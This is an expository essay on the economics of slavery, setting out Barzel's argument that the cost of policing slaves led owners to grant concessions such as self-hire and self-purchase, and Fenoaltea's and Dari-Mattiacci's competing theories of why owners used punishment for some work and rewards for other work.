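# Property rights over a slave's attributes and the cost of measuring effort

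## What a slave owner owned in law and in practice

Economists who study slavery ask how owners turned a legal claim over a person into work and income, and why their methods varied so much by place and crop. In the American South and the West Indies, owners held nearly complete legal title to the people they enslaved. Yet many of them let slaves keep their time after finishing a set task, find paid work for themselves, hold property, or even buy their freedom. Yoram Barzel (1931–2022), an economist at the University of Washington, argued in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977) that owners did this because of the cost of watching people work and making them do it, and later economists have built on the idea. This explanation does not excuse the owners, and its accuracy does not depend on whether they knew slavery was wrong.

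Barzel was reading the history of slavery for evidence of how hard slaves worked when he came across slaves who had bought their own freedom, according to *Yoram Barzel*, a memoir by his co-author (Allen, 2024). This looked like a contradiction in terms. According to the *Introduction* to Barzel's book on property rights (Barzel, 2012), the law gave owners "virtually absolute rights" and slaves almost none. A slave could not legally own money, so it is unclear where the price could have come from. It is also unclear why an owner would free a slave in exchange for the money, since no court or official would have stopped him from keeping both.

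Slaves rarely bought their own freedom. The Spanish had a recognised procedure for it, *coartación*, but Engerman's *Some Considerations Relating to Property Rights in Man* (1973) cites an estimate that even at its peak in the 1850s no more than 0.6% of slaves a year could have reached freedom this way. In the United States in 1860, manumissions of every kind, paid and unpaid, ran at about an eighth of that rate, or roughly one slave in 1,300 a year, and Engerman calls the self-purchased share trivial. Self-purchase is therefore no evidence that American slavery was mild or was dissolving by itself. But if the law fully described what owners held in practice, self-purchase should have been absent, or rare enough to attribute to a few eccentric owners, and Barzel thought the cases too regular for that.

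Barzel takes one example from Frederick Law Olmsted, a journalist who travelled through the slave states in the 1850s. The executor of an estate was in charge of a "very smart man" who ought to have been earning the estate $150 a year. In one year his wages came to $18 and his doctor's bills to $45. After trying everything else, the executor offered him his freedom for a sum that Olmsted remembered as $400. The man took extra work in a tobacco factory, got some help from a brother who was already free, soon paid, and left for Philadelphia. This is a single anecdote, told from the owner's side, and the man may really have been ill for part of that year. Still, it strongly suggests that the estate held legal title to a great deal of labour that it could not make him perform.

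### Legal rights and economic rights

A slave owner's legal title had few limits. *Life in the Gulag*, a property-rights study of forced labour from the Cato Institute, describes antebellum owners as full residual claimants, meaning that they kept all the output left after fixed obligations were met, along with any rise in the slave's sale price. There were laws to protect slaves, but no slave could testify against his or her master, and in some states no black person could testify against a white one. The study therefore treats those laws as irrelevant to what an owner chose to spend on a slave's upkeep. A parliamentary commission reported in 1823 that every black person in Barbados counted as a slave until he or she could legally prove otherwise.

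Law and custom limit most property rights, as Engerman notes, and they also limited the rights of slave owners. In the American South, the public disapproved of owners who sold or gave slaves their freedom, and state legislatures often restricted the practice. These restrictions reduced the owner's legal rights without benefiting the slave.

Barzel's way into the puzzle was to separate two things that the word "own" runs together. A *legal right* is a claim that the state recognises and enforces. An *economic right*, in Barzel's sense, is a person's expected ability to use or benefit from something, whether or not the law recognises it. Older economists had mostly sorted property rights into rights to use a thing, to take its fruits and to use it up, and Foss (2007), in *Barzel on Property Rights*, observes that these categories often kept a legal flavour. Barzel's definition turns instead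 on what people "believe they can do". For Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, economic rights are what people are ultimately after, and legal rights are a means of getting them. (The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects that mere control is possession and that "property" should mean a claim the law sanctions.)

Legal and economic rights to the same asset can differ widely. A thief who steals a car and drives it for a year has no legal right to it but a fairly good economic one. A landowner may have sound title to the minerals under his fields but a weaker economic right to them, because his neighbours reach them through tunnels that he finds too expensive to guard. Barzel and Allen (2023) illustrate this second case with made-up numbers in *Economic Property Rights*. They write the strength of a right as a probability, $b^n_{jr}$, which is the chance that person $n$ will get his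 or her way when exercising right $r$ over feature $j$ of the asset. The landowner's chance of keeping others out of the minerals is 0.5, and each of two neighbours has a 0.25 chance. His chance of using the minerals himself is 0.6, one neighbour's is 0.1, and some part of the minerals belongs to nobody. The same deed covers the surface acreage, where his probabilities are all 1.

Legal rights usually strengthen economic rights, because police and courts are cheaper than private guards, but on this view they are neither necessary nor sufficient for economic rights. Barzel (2012) writes in *Slavery* that forced slavery began in theft. Captors controlled their captives, as thieves control stolen goods, before any buyer's government issued a title to them. The law then turned that control into legal ownership.

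Barzel and Allen also recognise a third kind of right, which they call natural rights, whose authority comes from God, nature or the shared standards of a community. They keep these separate from economic and legal rights, so in their scheme a slaveholder could have both control and the law on his side without any moral entitlement. When an economist writes that an owner "had" an economic right to a slave's labour, the claim is about what the owner was able to do in practice.

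### A person as a bundle of attributes

Barzel calls the landowner's acreage and minerals *attributes*, meaning separately valuable features of a person or thing. Most things have many attributes, and different people can control different ones. If the landowner lets the fields to a farmer, the farmer decides how hard to work the soil and may exhaust it at the landowner's expense, while the landowner still decides who gets the land next. Barzel and Allen call this divided ownership. Sometimes the parties divide an asset on purpose because it is worth more that way, and sometimes the division arises because one party finds it too expensive to stop the other.

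Owners can't always keep the value of what they legally own, usually because some attribute of it is hard to measure. *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (Barzel 1982) gives the example of a bin of oranges. Customers want juice, but the skin hides the pulp. The seller therefore charges by weight, which he can measure easily and accurately, and oranges at the same price per pound contain different amounts of juice. Customers pick through the bin for the best ones. Someone who wants only oranges from the best quarter will handle about four for each one bought, and will get extra juice that the price did not cover. The seller legally owned that juice until the sale. He could have kept its value by sorting the oranges more finely and charging more for the good ones, but past some point sorting costs more than it brings in. The value he gives up by not sorting further is, in Barzel's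 phrase, in the public domain, and other people will spend time and effort to capture it.

Slavery fits this scheme with one large difference. Allen describes a slave as a complex bundle of attributes, most of them known only to the slave, who could also change or disguise them. Like the orange seller, the owner could lose value he had not measured, but he lost it to the slave rather than to a buyer picking out the best oranges.

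An owner could easily take control of some of a slave's attributes. Anyone could see where a slave was and whether he or she had turned up in the field. Owners housed slaves on plantation grounds, moved them and sold them. Race also made escape easier to police, because there were few free black people in the South and a black stranger attracted suspicion. Barzel suggests that white servitude may have died out earlier largely because people could not tell an escaped white servant from a free white person.

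It was harder to control what slaves ate and drank. Owners wanted slaves fit for work, so they gave out food, clothing and medicine rather than cash, which slaves would spend on what they themselves wanted. But slaves could still trade their rations, and some planters handed out the week's food on Wednesday so that none would be left to exchange for whiskey on Sunday. One manager had a standing offer to buy the land of nearby white liquor sellers for much more than it was worth if they would leave. Slaves also hid pills and swore they had swallowed them, because recovering fully meant going back to work. These stories also come from Olmsted, and we can't tell from them how common such practices were. They do show that people with complete legal authority over a slave's diet were willing to pay a lot to enforce it.

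An owner could not simply take a slave's pace, care, knowledge or goodwill. Olmsted watched an overseer ride along a line of field hands, and each time he reached one end, the slaves at the other end stopped work until he turned round. Slaves also had a reason to be careless with tools, since a broken one could mean a rest, and owners constantly complained of sabotage. Knowledge was even harder to take, especially a slave's knowledge of what he or she could really do, because a slave who expected the owner to act on it had good reason to hide it. On goodwill, one owner told Olmsted that slaves obeyed only as far as they saw they must to avoid punishment. An owner could whip a slave for working slowly if he knew that the work was slow, but not for failing to mention a better way of doing it, because he would never learn that there was one.

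The *policing cost*, or supervision cost, is what an owner spends to find out what a slave can do and to make the slave do it. It varied with the work as well as the worker, so no single list of cheap and costly attributes holds for every plantation. Where policing an attribute cost more than the attribute was worth to the owner, the slave kept some control over it, whatever the terms of the deed of sale. Barzel calls such a slave a part owner of himself or herself. The phrase is uncomfortable, and the control it describes was very limited, perhaps a few minutes' rest while the overseer was at the far end of the row. Barzel's term "slave contract" needs the same caution, because the forced slave had agreed to nothing. He uses it to compare how many attributes changed hands, a few for a short time when a free worker takes a job, and nearly all of them for life in forced slavery.

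### The historical arrangements and the emulated worker

Owners organized slaves' work in several ways, which gave slaves varying control over their time and earnings. Under the *gang system*, slaves worked in groups and a driver set the pace for the whole day. Under the *task system*, each slave had a daily quota, and once it was done the rest of the day was largely his or her own. In *self-hire*, a slave found paid work, paid the owner a fixed sum and kept the rest, which made the slave the residual claimant. In *self-purchase*, a slave bought his or her freedom from the owner. *Manumission* was the legal act by which an owner freed a slave, with or without payment.

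A *concession* is any control, income, time or prospect of freedom that an owner leaves to a slave because doing so is profitable. Barzel argues that a concession could cost an owner less than the policing it replaced. Some owners may have been kind, but Barzel assumes that they sought to maximise their wealth and sees how much this assumption can explain.

If owners made concessions because finding things out was costly, it matters whether that cost could ever disappear. The extreme case is an *emulation*, a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Suppose someone owned an emulation with as complete a legal title as a planter had to a slave. The owner could inspect its workings while it thought. The owner could also make a *copy*, a second emulation that starts with the same memories and skills and then develops separately,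 or *reset* the emulation to an earlier saved state, erasing whatever it had since remembered, learned or suffered. A planter could do none of this. Whether anyone should have such power over a mind is a moral question that we can't answer by studying the economics of supervision. The economic question is whether pace, care, knowledge and goodwill would now be as easy to seize as location always was, or whether the owner would still have some reason to concede anything.

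## Why costly supervision leads owners to cede rights

Barzel began his 1977 article with an imaginary owner who could watch a slave, and force him or her to work, at no cost. No real planter could do this. If such an owner would concede nothing, real owners must have made concessions because of something missing from the imaginary case, which Barzel identifies as the cost of policing.

He assumed that free workers care about rest, a bearable pace and pleasant conditions as well as money, while owners care only about wealth. Under these assumptions, an owner values a slave's rest only if it makes the slave more productive later.

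### An owner who can police for free

Take one worker and count what he or she produces in a day of $h$ hours. Barzel calls this gross product, $GP$. Some of it has to go on productive consumption, $PC$, meaning the food, clothing and care that a person needs to keep working at that level. Net product is the remainder:

$$NP(h) = GP(h) - PC(h)$$

The same person would have a higher gross product curve as a slave than as a free worker. A free worker chooses a pace partly to make the day tolerable. An owner doesn't bear the discomfort of the work and so has no reason to allow for it, but must still spread the slave's effort sensibly over a working life. Upkeep is also higher for a slave, because harder work takes more food.

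If policing costs nothing, the owner makes the slave work until net product is greatest, the point at which one more hour would add as much to upkeep as to output. Fatigue keeps this point below twenty-four hours a day. A free worker with no savings and no debts stops earlier, when another hour's earnings are no longer worth the lost rest. The slave receives only upkeep, because a wealth-maximising owner has no reason to pay more.

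Barzel then compares the slave with a free person who owes a debt as large as that maximum net product. To repay it and stay alive, the debtor must work the same hours at the same pace and live on the same upkeep. Barzel thinks it does not matter, in this imaginary case, whether we call the person a slave or a free debtor. The equivalence covers only work and consumption. Barzel's diagram leaves out the sale of slaves' children at auction, which free debtors in the American South did not face.

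Now suppose that the slave wants to buy his or her freedom. The owner will ask for the present value of everything he expects to extract. If that is $N$ a year for $T$ years, and the interest rate is $r$, the price is

$$P=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N}{(1+r)^t}$$

The slave owns nothing and must borrow all of $P$. A loan at the same rate costs exactly $N$ a year to repay, which is the entire net product of working at the hardest pace. Barzel writes that the freed slave's performance "would not change one iota". He adds in a footnote that if these conditions applied everywhere, forced slavery would never emerge.

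He bases this on a later part of the article, about theft. Conquerors usually give up looting and take tribute instead, because people value their own things more than a thief does and will pay to keep them. A captive who could borrow against a lifetime of fully enforced work could offer the captor as much as any slave buyer would, and the captor would have no reason to refuse. The captive would then be a debtor, but would still lose everything he or she could produce beyond upkeep, for life.

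The footnote's argument depends on equal access to credit as well as on free policing. For example, with made-up numbers, if $N$ is \$70, $T$ is 20 years and the owner's interest rate is 8%, the price of freedom is \$687. A lender who charged the slave 12% would want about \$92 a year, which is more than the \$70 the slave can produce after upkeep. In his conclusion Barzel mentions only policing costs. The footnote and the conclusion are consistent if credit is expensive because lenders also have trouble making people pay, and in another footnote he attributes the credit constraint to transaction costs.

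### When policing has a price

A real owner could misjudge how much a slave was able to produce or how much upkeep that required, and his mistakes had uneven effects. An owner who overrated a slave's strength, or underfed him, lost output, and the slave suffered as well. An owner who underrated the slave also lost output, but the slave gained from the mistake. (This is the root of the ratchet problem, in which workers hide their ability because good performance would raise the quota they must meet later.)

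Barzel assumes that policing has diminishing returns. A second overseer prevents less idling than the first, and at some point another would cost more than the idling he would prevent. The owner stops adding overseers at that point, before he has full control, and tolerates the idling that remains. The slave values this idling, so his income is above zero. The owner may also profit from giving the slave money or goods. Barzel says that paying a slave would be a contradiction in terms if policing were free, but when policing is costly, payment can be the cheapest way to get the work done.

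Policing costs also limit where slavery can last. Driving slaves harder raises their output, but the owner must subtract the cost of policing them from it. If a slave would produce more when free than this net output, the owner gains more by selling the slave his or her freedom. Barzel concludes that, after policing costs, "slavery endured only where it proved to be more productive" than free labour.

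As evidence that control was costly, he cites the rations that owners gave slaves instead of cash to keep them fit for work. Convenience, the usual economic explanation for payment in kind, does not account for these rations. One simple ration formula is less trouble than many separate transactions, but some of Olmsted's planters went to extra trouble to steer what slaves consumed. One kept a store that sold slaves popular goods at wholesale prices, which drew them away from the grog-shops. The manager who tried to buy out the liquor sellers also sold slaves flour for rather less than it cost him, so that they would spend their money on it instead of drink.

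Comparing food with alcohol gives a sharper test of the convenience explanation. Slaves grew, hunted and sometimes stole extra food, and Barzel expects that owners did not mind them eating more, since it made them stronger. Liquor lowered output, and Barzel counts about a dozen mentions of it in the historian Kenneth Stampp's *The Peculiar Institution* (1956), nearly all about owners trying to keep slaves from drinking, except at Christmas. Barzel considers the convenience explanation refuted. That seems fair for the plantations he cites, though some owners may have feared drunken disorder more than lost work.

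### An illustration with invented numbers

The following figures are hypothetical. An owner can supervise a slave or let the slave manage his or her own work in return for a fixed fee.

| | Supervised | Self-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 80 | 90 |
| Upkeep | 30 | 30 |
| Fee to the owner | none | 40 |
| Cost of policing or of collecting the fee | 25 | 5 |
| Slave keeps | 0 | 20 |
| Owner nets | 25 | 35 |

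Under supervision the owner nets 80 − 30 − 25 = 25. Under self-management the slave produces 90, pays 30 for upkeep and a fee of 40, and keeps 20, while the owner nets 40 − 5 = 35. The owner gains 10 from self-management and so has a self-interested reason to allow it.

The owner and slave together gain 30, of which 10 is extra output and 20 is enforcement the owner no longer pays for. The fee determines how they split this gain. Any fee above 30 leaves the owner better off than supervision would. A fee of 60 would take everything beyond upkeep, leaving the slave no reason to produce 90.

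If supervised output stays at 80, the owner prefers supervision once policing costs less than 15, because he then nets more than 35. In practice he would probably switch before the cost fell that far, because he would police more as it became cheaper and so push output above 80.

The owner can also sell the slave. If a planter whose work was easy to supervise could net 45 a year from the same person, he could offer more than the slave is worth to an owner who gets 35 a year from self-management. So an owner has reason to concede rights only if the work is hard to supervise and the slave is worth more to him in that work than a buyer would pay to put the slave in a field under a driver.

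### Testing the premises

Barzel's argument comes down to five premises, although he doesn't number them and leaves the last one unstated.

1. Owners seek the largest net income they can get from their slaves.
2. Slaves have wants of their own and act on them when they can.
3. Finding out what slaves can do, and making them do it, costs so much that owners stop short of full control.
4. In some work, a concession costs the owner less than the policing it replaces.
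5. The slave expects to keep what the owner has conceded.

If all five are true, owners will make concessions in that kind of work even if they do not care about the slave at all.

Barzel held that slaves had wants of their own, which put him at odds with Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. Their *Time on the Cross* (1974), an influential and bitterly disputed statistical study of American slavery, argued that ordinary slaves could be diligent workers who shared their masters' Protestant work ethic. Barzel found this puzzling. Owners had every reason to encourage such an ethic, but slaves had at least as much reason to violate it, since their work brought them nothing. What happened after emancipation supports him. According to Econlib's entry on American slavery, the labour input of former slaves fell by almost one-third, as women and children left the fields and the elderly no longer had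 to work. Former slaves chose to work much less than their owners had made them work, so their wants had clearly differed from their owners'.

The evidence that policing was expensive is more indirect. Sale prices show that buyers cared about this cost. A disabled or unreliable slave could sell for up to 65% less than a prime field hand, though that figure combines people who were unable to work with those who refused to. Barzel has no figure for what a planter spent on watching and punishing slaves. He infers the cost from rations, shirking and self-purchase, which are also what he wants the cost to explain. An independent measure, such as overseers' wages compared across crops, would make the argument much stronger.

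Owners also didn't bear the full cost of policing. Most able-bodied white men in the slave states had to serve on slave patrols, pay a fine or hire a substitute, whether or not they owned slaves. Econlib reports an estimate that their time was worth \$4.5 million a year. Patrols guarded mainly against escape rather than slow work, but they made coercion cheaper for large owners. In the illustration, if other people bore 12 of the 25 that policing costs, the owner would pay 13 and go back to supervision, even though the work would be no easier to police. Government subsidies for control can therefore lead an owner to withhold a concession that would otherwise be profitable.

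The premise that concessions are sometimes cheaper than policing fits the broad pattern of occupations. Southern owners relied more on positive incentives where work took skill, initiative or self-discipline, and slaves who were carpenters or masons could often choose their own employers. Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom* describes a similar pattern in ancient Rome, where owners used physical punishment for simple manual tasks and rewards for work that took thought. Nearly three-quarters of American slaves worked in plantation agriculture, where punishment was generally cheaper, so the premise also explains why most owners conceded so little.

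Running away was easier near the free states, which offers a further check on Barzel's argument. According to Econlib, the threat of runaways sped up voluntary manumission in Delaware and Maryland, and by 1860, 90% of Delaware's black population and half of Maryland's were free. Barzel would expect more manumission where escape was easier, though these states also differed from the cotton South in their crops and politics.

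In his article, Barzel takes it for granted that slaves could expect to keep what they had gained. In the illustration, a slave who expects the owner to seize the 20 at the end of the year has no reason to earn it. The owner then loses the extra output too, which gives him some reason to keep his word, but perhaps not enough when he needs cash or is about to sell.

### Owners who wanted to dominate

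The premise that owners sought wealth is the most controversial of the five. Adam Smith thought slave labour was the most expensive kind, and in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he explained its survival by saying that "the pride of man makes him love to domineer". He thought people preferred slaves to free workers, even at a loss of income, wherever the law allowed it and the work could bear the expense. Such an owner might refuse a profitable concession because he enjoyed giving orders.

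Economists can check one consequence of Smith's explanation. If buyers had been willing to pay for the pleasure of domination, they would have bid up the price of slaves, and slaves would have earned them less than other investments. According to Econlib, the average return on slaves in the American South was between 8% and 10%, comparable to the return on other capital in the United States at the time. This finding is well established after a long debate. It suggests that the typical buyer gave up little or no income to dominate.

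Owners' spending on slaves' health supports the same conclusion. Fogel and Engerman were puzzled that slave women died in childbirth less often than southern white women, while slave infants died more often than white infants. Barzel explained this by prices. A woman of childbearing age sold for \$400 to \$500 and an infant for about a tenth of that, so an owner would spend far more to save the mother. A poor white family valued both lives but could not borrow against the future labour of either. The owner's horrible calculation fits the mortality figures, although hard field work by nursing mothers might have caused the same infant deaths regardless of prices.

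The return on slaves is weak evidence of how much owners enjoyed command when that enjoyment cost them nothing. On a cotton plantation, an owner who liked to domineer and one who wanted only money would both have hired a driver. The two motives conflict only where a concession would be more profitable than control. In the illustration the difference is 10 a year, so an owner who would pay more than that for the satisfaction of command keeps supervising, and one who would pay less makes the concession. The concessions owners made show that some of them valued this satisfaction less than the money. We can't tell from the records of those owners how many others refused.

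The sociologist Orlando Patterson raises a deeper difficulty in *Slavery and Social Death*. He holds that the ideas of freedom and of property were both bound up with the rise of slavery, and that Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists were right to see a necessary connection between their love of their own freedom and its denial to others. If so, slavery gave free people a standing they would otherwise have lacked. Some of them owned no slaves and so never affected slave prices, but their interest in that standing could still have affected the law. By the Civil War, seven slave states had banned manumission without specific legislative approval, although this stopped individual owners from making profitable bargains. Barzel's explanation is that large communities of free black people would have made escape easier and so raised every owner's policing costs. A society seeking racial domination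 would have passed the same laws, so we can't tell from the laws alone which explanation is right.

These laws also weaken Barzel's claim about where slavery survived. He argued that owners would sell slaves their freedom wherever free labour was more productive, but owners could do this only where the law allowed it. Econlib concludes that many slaves were less productive than they would have been if free. Barzel's account of concessions doesn't depend on that claim, since owners could let slaves manage their own work without freeing them, but we can't assume that slavery survived only where it was productive.

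Owners could also profit from slaves in ways that Barzel's labour model omits. In *The New Economics of Cape Slavery*, a survey of research on the Cape Colony in southern Africa, Fourie (2026) treats slaves as wealth and loan collateral as well as workers. An owner who held a slave as wealth or collateral might give up daily control but keep the legal title.

### Fogel and Engerman's figures

Barzel's model implies that, if policing cost nothing, a slave would produce more than an equally able free worker and consume more of whatever keeps a person working. He compared these implications with figures from *Time on the Cross*, in which Fogel and Engerman found that southern slave farms were 28% more efficient than southern free farms, measured as output per combined unit of land, labour and capital. They also found that slave plantations in the newer southern states were 53% more efficient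 than free northern farms, and that slaves' diets contained at least 10% more calories than those of free people.

Fogel and Engerman credited the plantation's superior organisation and the quality of its labour. Barzel called this "entirely meaningless", arguing that the labour was special only because the workers were slaves, and that white slaves would have worked just as hard. If large plantations had been more efficient for reasons other than force, someone should have run one with hired workers, but Fogel and Engerman themselves found no large southern farms that relied on free wage labour. One owner told Olmsted that white men could not be driven because "they wouldn't stand it".

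Barzel also tried to explain why larger plantations looked more efficient. He supposed, quite arbitrarily as he admits, that a slave works twice as hard as a free person. If $L_s$ and $L_f$ are the shares of slave and free labour on a farm, and labour accounts for 0.58 of all inputs, then a count of heads understates the real input by enough to raise measured productivity by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2L_s+L_f}{L_s+L_f}\right)^{0.58}$$

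This comes to 1.06 on the smallest farms, where 11% of the people were slaves, and 1.47 on farms with more than a hundred people, where 95% were slaves. The apparent advantage of size could have come from having more people under compulsion.

The diet figures are less useful, because people who do more physical work need more calories under almost any theory, including one in which owners were kind. Barzel does find some evidence in the types of food. Slaves ate corn and sweet potatoes where free people ate wheat and white potatoes, and Fogel and Engerman considered the slaves' foods just as nourishing or better. An owner looking for cheap calories would choose this diet, so it doesn't show that he treated slaves well. Barzel likens a planter who starved his workers to a truck owner who withheld gasoline.

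Other economists attacked the productivity estimates almost at once. Paul David, Peter Temin and Gavin Wright gave reasons to think them biased upwards, though Barzel noted that none of them had reversed the result with a full recalculation. Stefano Fenoaltea pointed out in 1981 that if slaves really produced more than free workers, good treatment could not be the reason, because employers of free labour could also offer rewards and only coercion was special to slavery. Fogel and Engerman eventually shifted their emphasis to the gang system. They wrote that slaves working under it did as much in about 35 minutes as a free farmer did in an hour. That is about 1.7 times the pace, not far below the doubling that Barzel had chosen arbitrarily.

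Economic historians now agree, according to Econlib, that slavery was profitable for owners and somewhat increased the output of cotton and other crops. Whether it was efficient is a separate question, because the extra output came from work that people would have refused at the wages on offer. Fogel and Engerman's estimate of what free workers would have demanded for such work implies that slaves lost \$84 million in 1850, while planters gained only about \$10 million. Fourie argues more generally that describing slavery as efficient is misleading when the welfare of the enslaved is ignored, and reports that research now focuses on how owners organised and sustained coercion. Scholars also still disagree about how much slavery contributed to national prosperity. Carden, Magness and colleagues (2025), in *Slavery*, describe a split between historians who attribute American and European wealth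 to slavery and economists who disagree.

None of this tests the cost of policing directly. A productivity gap would appear if owners had perfect control, but also if control was costly and slavery survived only where it was profitable. Barzel adopts the second explanation once he drops the assumption that policing is free. His prediction about working hours is very hard to refute, because he says that slaves must have worked either longer or harder, and takes evidence of shorter hours to imply more intense effort.

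Barzel distinguishes finding evidence that fits a hypothesis from specifying in advance what would refute it, and says that some of his evidence is of the first, inferior kind. Slave societies differed so much that he could rarely find data independent of the cases that had suggested the idea to him. He concludes that his tests "have less power than one would hope".

### The 2023 edition

The second edition of Barzel's *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* opened with the puzzle of self-purchase and had a separate chapter on slavery. The third edition, co-authored by his former student Douglas Allen, came out in 2023, after Barzel's death. It covers slavery on pages 223 to 231 of chapter 12, "Nonwage Labor Markets", alongside factory colonies, indentured servants and the law of master and servant. The discussion still includes theft, manumission, Fogel and Engerman's work and a diagram of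 slave labour supply.

The larger change is in the surrounding theory. Barzel and Allen open the book with the Coase Theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. It holds roughly that if people could bargain and enforce agreements at no cost, they would put resources to their most valuable use whoever owned them at the start. Barzel and Allen use the theorem to show that ownership matters only because of transaction costs, which they define as "the costs of strengthening a given distribution of economic property rights". Policing a slave becomes one of many examples of these costs. Barzel and Allen then suppose that the observed distribution of rights maximises wealth net of these costs.

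That claim is bolder than any in the 1977 article and easier to misuse. Anyone can explain any arrangement by assuming that the alternatives cost more, unless somebody measures those costs separately. The claim also concerns wealth rather than welfare or justice, and in forced slavery the wealth includes stolen people.

Barzel and Allen argue in *Economic Property Rights*, the book's second chapter, that maximising the value of rights requires a person's share of the residual to rise with his or her contribution to average output. A field hand who worked at a driver's pace had little control over the size of the crop, while a carpenter who found his own customers largely determined his own earnings. By this rule, the carpenter should keep more of the residual than the field hand, even if both have the same owner and the same legal status.

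## Punishment and reward when effort is seen imperfectly

An owner could try to get good work out of a carpenter by beating him, as overseers did with field hands, instead of letting him keep more of his earnings. Barzel's policing costs don't explain why an owner would threaten one slave with a whip and offer another money or the prospect of freedom. Two later economists, Stefano Fenoaltea and Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci, have tried to explain this choice, but they disagree about whether it depends on what the owner can see or on how pain affects the worker.

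### Five meanings of "measuring effort"

Suppose a Roman landowner sends a slave to prune vines and wants to know how hard he worked. The easiest things to check are how long he was in the vineyard and whether his arms were moving. The owner can also check output by counting the vines he pruned.

Care is harder to judge, because a badly cut vine may look fine until it fails to bear the following year. The slave's capacity is harder still, because a slow man doing his best can prune as many vines as a fast man taking it easy. The owner may also want to know whether the slave chose the best action. Perhaps he should have left the pruning that day to prop up a row that was about to fall. To judge that, the owner would have to know what the slave could see at the time and what would have happened if he had done something else.

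A good measure of one aspect of a slave's work can be a poor guide to the others. An owner who counts the vines a slave cuts and punishes low counts will probably get a lot of vines cut badly. Economists call what the owner observes, such as hours or output, a *signal*, from which he infers the effort he didn't see.

### Pain and careful work

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, divides labour into effort and carefulness. Every job needs some of both, and jobs differ in the mix. He compares them in the way economists compare labour-intensive and capital-intensive production. Draw a graph with effort along the bottom and carefulness up the side, and join up all the combinations that give the same output. The steepness of the curve at any point is

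$$\frac{\text{extra output from a little more effort}}{\text{extra output from a little more carefulness}}$$

The curve is steep for hauling ore, because it would take an enormous amount of care to make up for hauling less, and much flatter for pruning vines. Fenoaltea's empirical claim is that the steepness depends on what the worker works with, such as land, tools and animals. Work around things that are expensive and easy to ruin is care-intensive, even if it is also exhausting.

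Fear of pain makes people work harder but less carefully, because anxious people make mistakes. Fenoaltea takes this from psychological research on arousal, including a finding that anger improves physical work but not mental work. He also cites the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote that no more than 20 to 25% of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, despite their training. This is doubtful evidence for a theory of pruning, because a soldier who doesn't fire may be hiding rather than fumbling, and a slave who fears a beating in the evening is not in the same state as a man under fire.

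Motivating slaves with pain also requires supervision, since somebody has to see who is slacking. The owner therefore chooses between overseers with whips and ordinary rewards. Fenoaltea expects owners to use overseers where a job needs mostly effort and rewards where it needs mostly care.

Fenoaltea roughly estimates how much property a careless or resentful slave could spoil. American slaves in 1860 worked with about \$600 of assets each, but most of this was land, which is hard to damage. He counts the livestock, equipment, buildings and a small part of the improvements to the land as vulnerable, which comes to about \$200 per slave. That was a quarter of the price of an average slave and an eighth of the price of a prime field hand.

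A Roman vineyard was far more fragile. Using figures from the Roman agricultural writer Columella and from modern historians, Fenoaltea puts the cost of establishing vines at about 2,000 sesterces per *iugerum* (roughly five-eighths of an acre). An ordinary slave cost about the same and could tend five *iugera*, so one man was in charge of vines worth about 10,000 sesterces, or five times his own price. Even if every such man had four dependents who did no work, the vines per slave would still have been worth as much as a slave.

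Historians had already noticed that slave gangs on ancient plantations needed closer supervision than American ones and were less efficient. One of them, Thomas Wiedemann, attributed this to inferior Roman practice, while Fenoaltea attributes it to the crops grown there, vines and olives. He thinks these crops were badly suited to hired hands and short-term tenants as well as to slave gangs.

Mining is a more awkward case, because some mines used slaves harshly and others freed them at a high rate. At Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the silver ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free, as Fenoaltea would expect. But in the Chocó region of Colombia, slave miners often gained their freedom. He replies that the Chocó mines were placer workings, where miners recover metal from loose gravel, which takes care more than effort. He may well be right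 about placer mining, but his theory is hard to test if he can decide which mines needed care after learning how the miners were treated.

The same worry applies to galleys. Fenoaltea points out that the technically superior arrangement of oars required skill, not only effort, and that the choice between free and slave crews also depended on the length of the campaigning season and whether the crew had to fight.

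Later research gives his psychology some support, though none of it involves physical punishment. *Agency and Anxiety* adds anxiety to a standard economic model of employer and worker, using the inverted-U hypothesis that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. It cites one review in which neuroticism, a trait that includes anxiety, mattered more for motivation than any other personality trait, and another in which it came second to conscientiousness for job performance. Those reviews compared employees of different temperaments and didn't test what happens when an employer frightens people.

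*Monetary Incentive Moderates Pain's Impact on Cognitive Effort* (Cancela, Gendolla and Silvestrini, 2022) reports two experiments in which pain made difficult mental tasks feel harder, and participants responded with more effort only when offered enough money. They worked while in pain rather than to avoid it, so the experiments didn't test threats. The results do suggest that hurting people is an unreliable way to get mental work out of them.

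### Pain and bad information

Dari-Mattiacci agrees with Fenoaltea that owners mostly punished slaves in simple jobs and rewarded them in complicated ones, but he disagrees about the reason. *Slavery and Information* (Dari-Mattiacci 2013) attributes the need for rewards to what the owner doesn't know, not to the effect of fear on the slave's hands.

In his model, the owner can't see effort and has to rely on a noisy signal of it. A task is simple if the signal is usually right and complex if it is often wrong. Running a shop, for instance, is complex because a slave may work hard all year and lose money when a ship sinks, or do nothing and make money when prices rise.

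Dari-Mattiacci then makes two assumptions about costs. First, an owner must pay a reward whenever the slave appears to have complied, while a threat costs nothing if the slave obeys and the owner can tell that he has. Second, carrying out a punishment damages the owner's investment, which includes what he paid for the slave, what he spent on training, and the value of any business he has entrusted to the slave. The damage may last a week, or it may be permanent, as with torture or execution.

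If the task is simple, the owner will prefer threats, because he rarely has to carry them out. When effort is hard to judge, the punishment has to be more severe to deter shirking, because a slave might escape it if he shirks and suffer it even if he works. The owner also ends up punishing more slaves who did what he wanted. If he has a lot invested in the slave, he then does better to switch to rewards, which have to grow as the task becomes harder to judge.

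Dari-Mattiacci credits Fenoaltea with explaining why owners rewarded some slaves and not others, which earlier theories about incentives had not done. But he thinks anxiety doesn't explain two facts. Roman rewards varied enormously, and some former slaves became richer than senators. Roman owners also continued to use physical punishment alongside rewards in work that required care. Fenoaltea could reply to the second point that even this work needs some effort, which fear can motivate. It is harder to see how he could explain the size of the largest rewards, since avoiding anxiety gives an owner no reason to make a slave rich.

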